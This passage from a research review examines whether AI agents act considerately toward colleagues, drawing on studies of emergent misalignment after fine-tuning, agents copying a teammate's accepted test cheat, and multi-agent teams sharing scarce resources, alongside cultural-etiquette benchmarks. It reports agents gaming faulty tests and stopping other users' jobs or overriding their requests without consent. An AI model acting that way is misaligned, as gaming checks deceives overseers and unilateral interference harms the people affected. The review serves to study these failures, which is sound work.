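The effect appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. It also appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers got worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. But stopping early may also limit broader learning, since Ren and colleagues found that abilities spread to new subjects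 only after long training. The two experiments used very different data, but a developer who trains for longer to get broader skills should probably check the model's conduct during training.

A robot that fails in a new corridor fails differently from the model that wrote about the gun. Raj and colleagues' cloned policy avoided people and then got lost, because it met situations that its examples didn't cover and moved poorly in them. The language model understood the sentence and completed it fluently. It had lost little ability, but it used that ability to a different end. A robot policy that outputs only speed and direction has few ways to show such a change. It would cut people off if the drivers it learned from had done so, but it could not also start lying about deliveries.

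In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a change as emergent misalignment only if it comes from fine-tuning, appears outside the subject of the training, and isn't just a loss of capability. Their benchmark therefore measures capability and coherence along with eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of these they also trained on the same questions with good answers. The models trained on good answers showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not the subject matter. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways.

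Good conduct can also spread beyond the training data. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a model fine-tuned on well-behaved answers also became safer in categories left out of its training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a few correct answers, even from another subject, was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces an apparently instant recovery largely to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. It is still unclear how stable these changes are.

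This evidence bears on considerateness only indirectly. Insecure code harms whoever later relies on it, but the researchers did not train models on records of office work in which an agent gets its task done in a way that disadvantages a colleague. Such records are far more common than deliberately bad code. It is not known whether training on them would make an agent slightly less considerate elsewhere or make no difference.

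### Copying a teammate

Agents can pick up norms by reading what other agents have done, as well as through training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task that could not be done. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows that model's results in several of the experiments.

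| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents can treat an "accepted" label on a cheat as permission to cheat. They often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning, and a single agent that saw no cheat still cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents that see a cheat also learn how to do it, which probably explains why so many copied one that was marked as rejected in the record.

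Cheating could carry over to an agent's next task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though they could no longer see anyone else's work, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. In a separate test, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

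Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But in another experiment Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the result doesn't show that Claude models in general are immune. The task also made cheating unusually tempting, because honest work always failed.

The experiments show what can go wrong when an agent takes its norms from whatever others do, although cheating on a test is different from inconveniencing a colleague. A robot can sensibly learn which side to pass on by watching people, because left and right are equally good and it only needs to match what most people do. But breaking other kinds of norms doesn't become acceptable because many people do it. If everyone in an office moves meetings without asking, an agent that learns from the calendar's history will see that this is normal,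 but not that some people collected their children late as a result. An agent would need to know which kind of norm it is dealing with before it copies anyone, and it can't learn that from observation alone.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes much closer to testing considerateness. It uses 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce, and compares a single agent serving everyone (a coordinator) with a team in which each user has their own agent and the agents can message each other. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so somebody else's routine appointment had to move.

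The table shows how well two Claude models did under each arrangement. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the maximum possible. A clinic case counted as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
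| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Of these experiments, the clinic most resembles the shared calendar in the previous section, because teams are scored on protecting someone who never asked for a change. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the urgent patient on a later day to avoid displacing a routine one, a polite-looking choice that favored the wrong patient. A few hand-written rules for this situation worked better than general good manners. Teams told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call succeeded in 95% of cases with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, more than either coordinator.

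In the computing-budget task, some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher because the budget went to more valuable work. A group's total output is therefore a poor measure of considerateness, just as a pushy robot can have a short travel time. Sonnet 5, also one of the models tested, judged whether agents had consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

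Larger teams often did nothing. As the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles a robot freezing because it can't count on anyone to make way. Adding a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value raised scores at every team size.

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that violated the request. Much of the failure came from agents acting before they read their messages. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had read it beforehand only 47% to 67% of the time. Even agents that had read the request followed it in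 only 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 19% to 36% for agents that had not.

Written house rules against overriding others reduced overrides but did not eliminate them. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read everything. With Opus 5, 73% of those orders kept the request, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. Robot planners similarly combine a penalty for getting close to people with a hard limit that prevents collisions.

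All the people in these scenarios are users, patients or members of a group booking, and the score comes from computer records. Nobody asked a real person how it felt to have their job stopped. Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, but did not test this.

### Etiquette and values in different countries

Considerate scheduling depends on where people live. A meeting moved to one o'clock on a Friday will cause little trouble in Munich but may clash with Friday prayers in Jakarta. To avoid such clashes, an agent must take local customs into account without a reminder.

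The earlier tests mostly compared models' opinions with those in international surveys. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA and found that the answers of Anthropic's model were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards those of people there, but the new answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. In 2024 Tao and colleagues found that five OpenAI models leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the three newest models, naming the country brought the answers closer to local ones for 71% to 81% of countries.

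*NormAd*, also from 2024, tests models on etiquette, which is closer to considerateness than opinions are. Rao and colleagues assembled about 2,600 short stories from 75 countries and asked models whether the behaviour in each was socially acceptable. The prompt gave the country, a broad cultural value or the specific custom. Models did better on English-speaking countries than on those of the Global South. Even when the prompt stated the custom, the best model answered about 82% of the questions correctly, compared with about 96% for people, so knowing the local rule is evidently not the only difficulty.

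*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared 12 models with countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their survey answers, and again found the models near Western countries that value self-expression. It also measured how much a model's answers changed when the researchers repeated or reworded a question. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), this noise was larger than the differences between models. If two models' average answers differ by half a point on a ten-point scale, and rewording the question moves either one by a full point, asking again could reverse their order. Some models also refused so many questions that they could not be placed on the map.

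*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that three assumptions behind such surveys fail under systematic testing: that a model has a stable cultural leaning regardless of how the test is built, that its answers on some issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it take on a particular culture's perspective. This weakens the case for simply naming the country, although an improvement in most countries is still useful.

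*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects to all survey comparisons, even when the answers are stable, and argues that they miss what cultural alignment should mean. The objection is persuasive for an agent that deals with people's calendars. A model could match a country's average views on religion or family exactly and still be wrong about when people there eat lunch. It could also be right about lunch and wrong about those views, which would be better for scheduling.

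An average is also a weak guide to any one person. Office habits may vary within a country as much as people's comfort with close contact does. But an agent can ask the colleague when a meeting would suit them, which a robot passing a stranger can't do.

In these cultural tests, models give an opinion or a judgement about a story and do not act. Paliskara and colleagues let agents act, but varied the requests and the resources, not the country. A direct test would give agents the same calendar task in several countries and ask the affected coworkers to rate the result. Karnan and colleagues similarly asked for ratings from the people their robot was driving towards.
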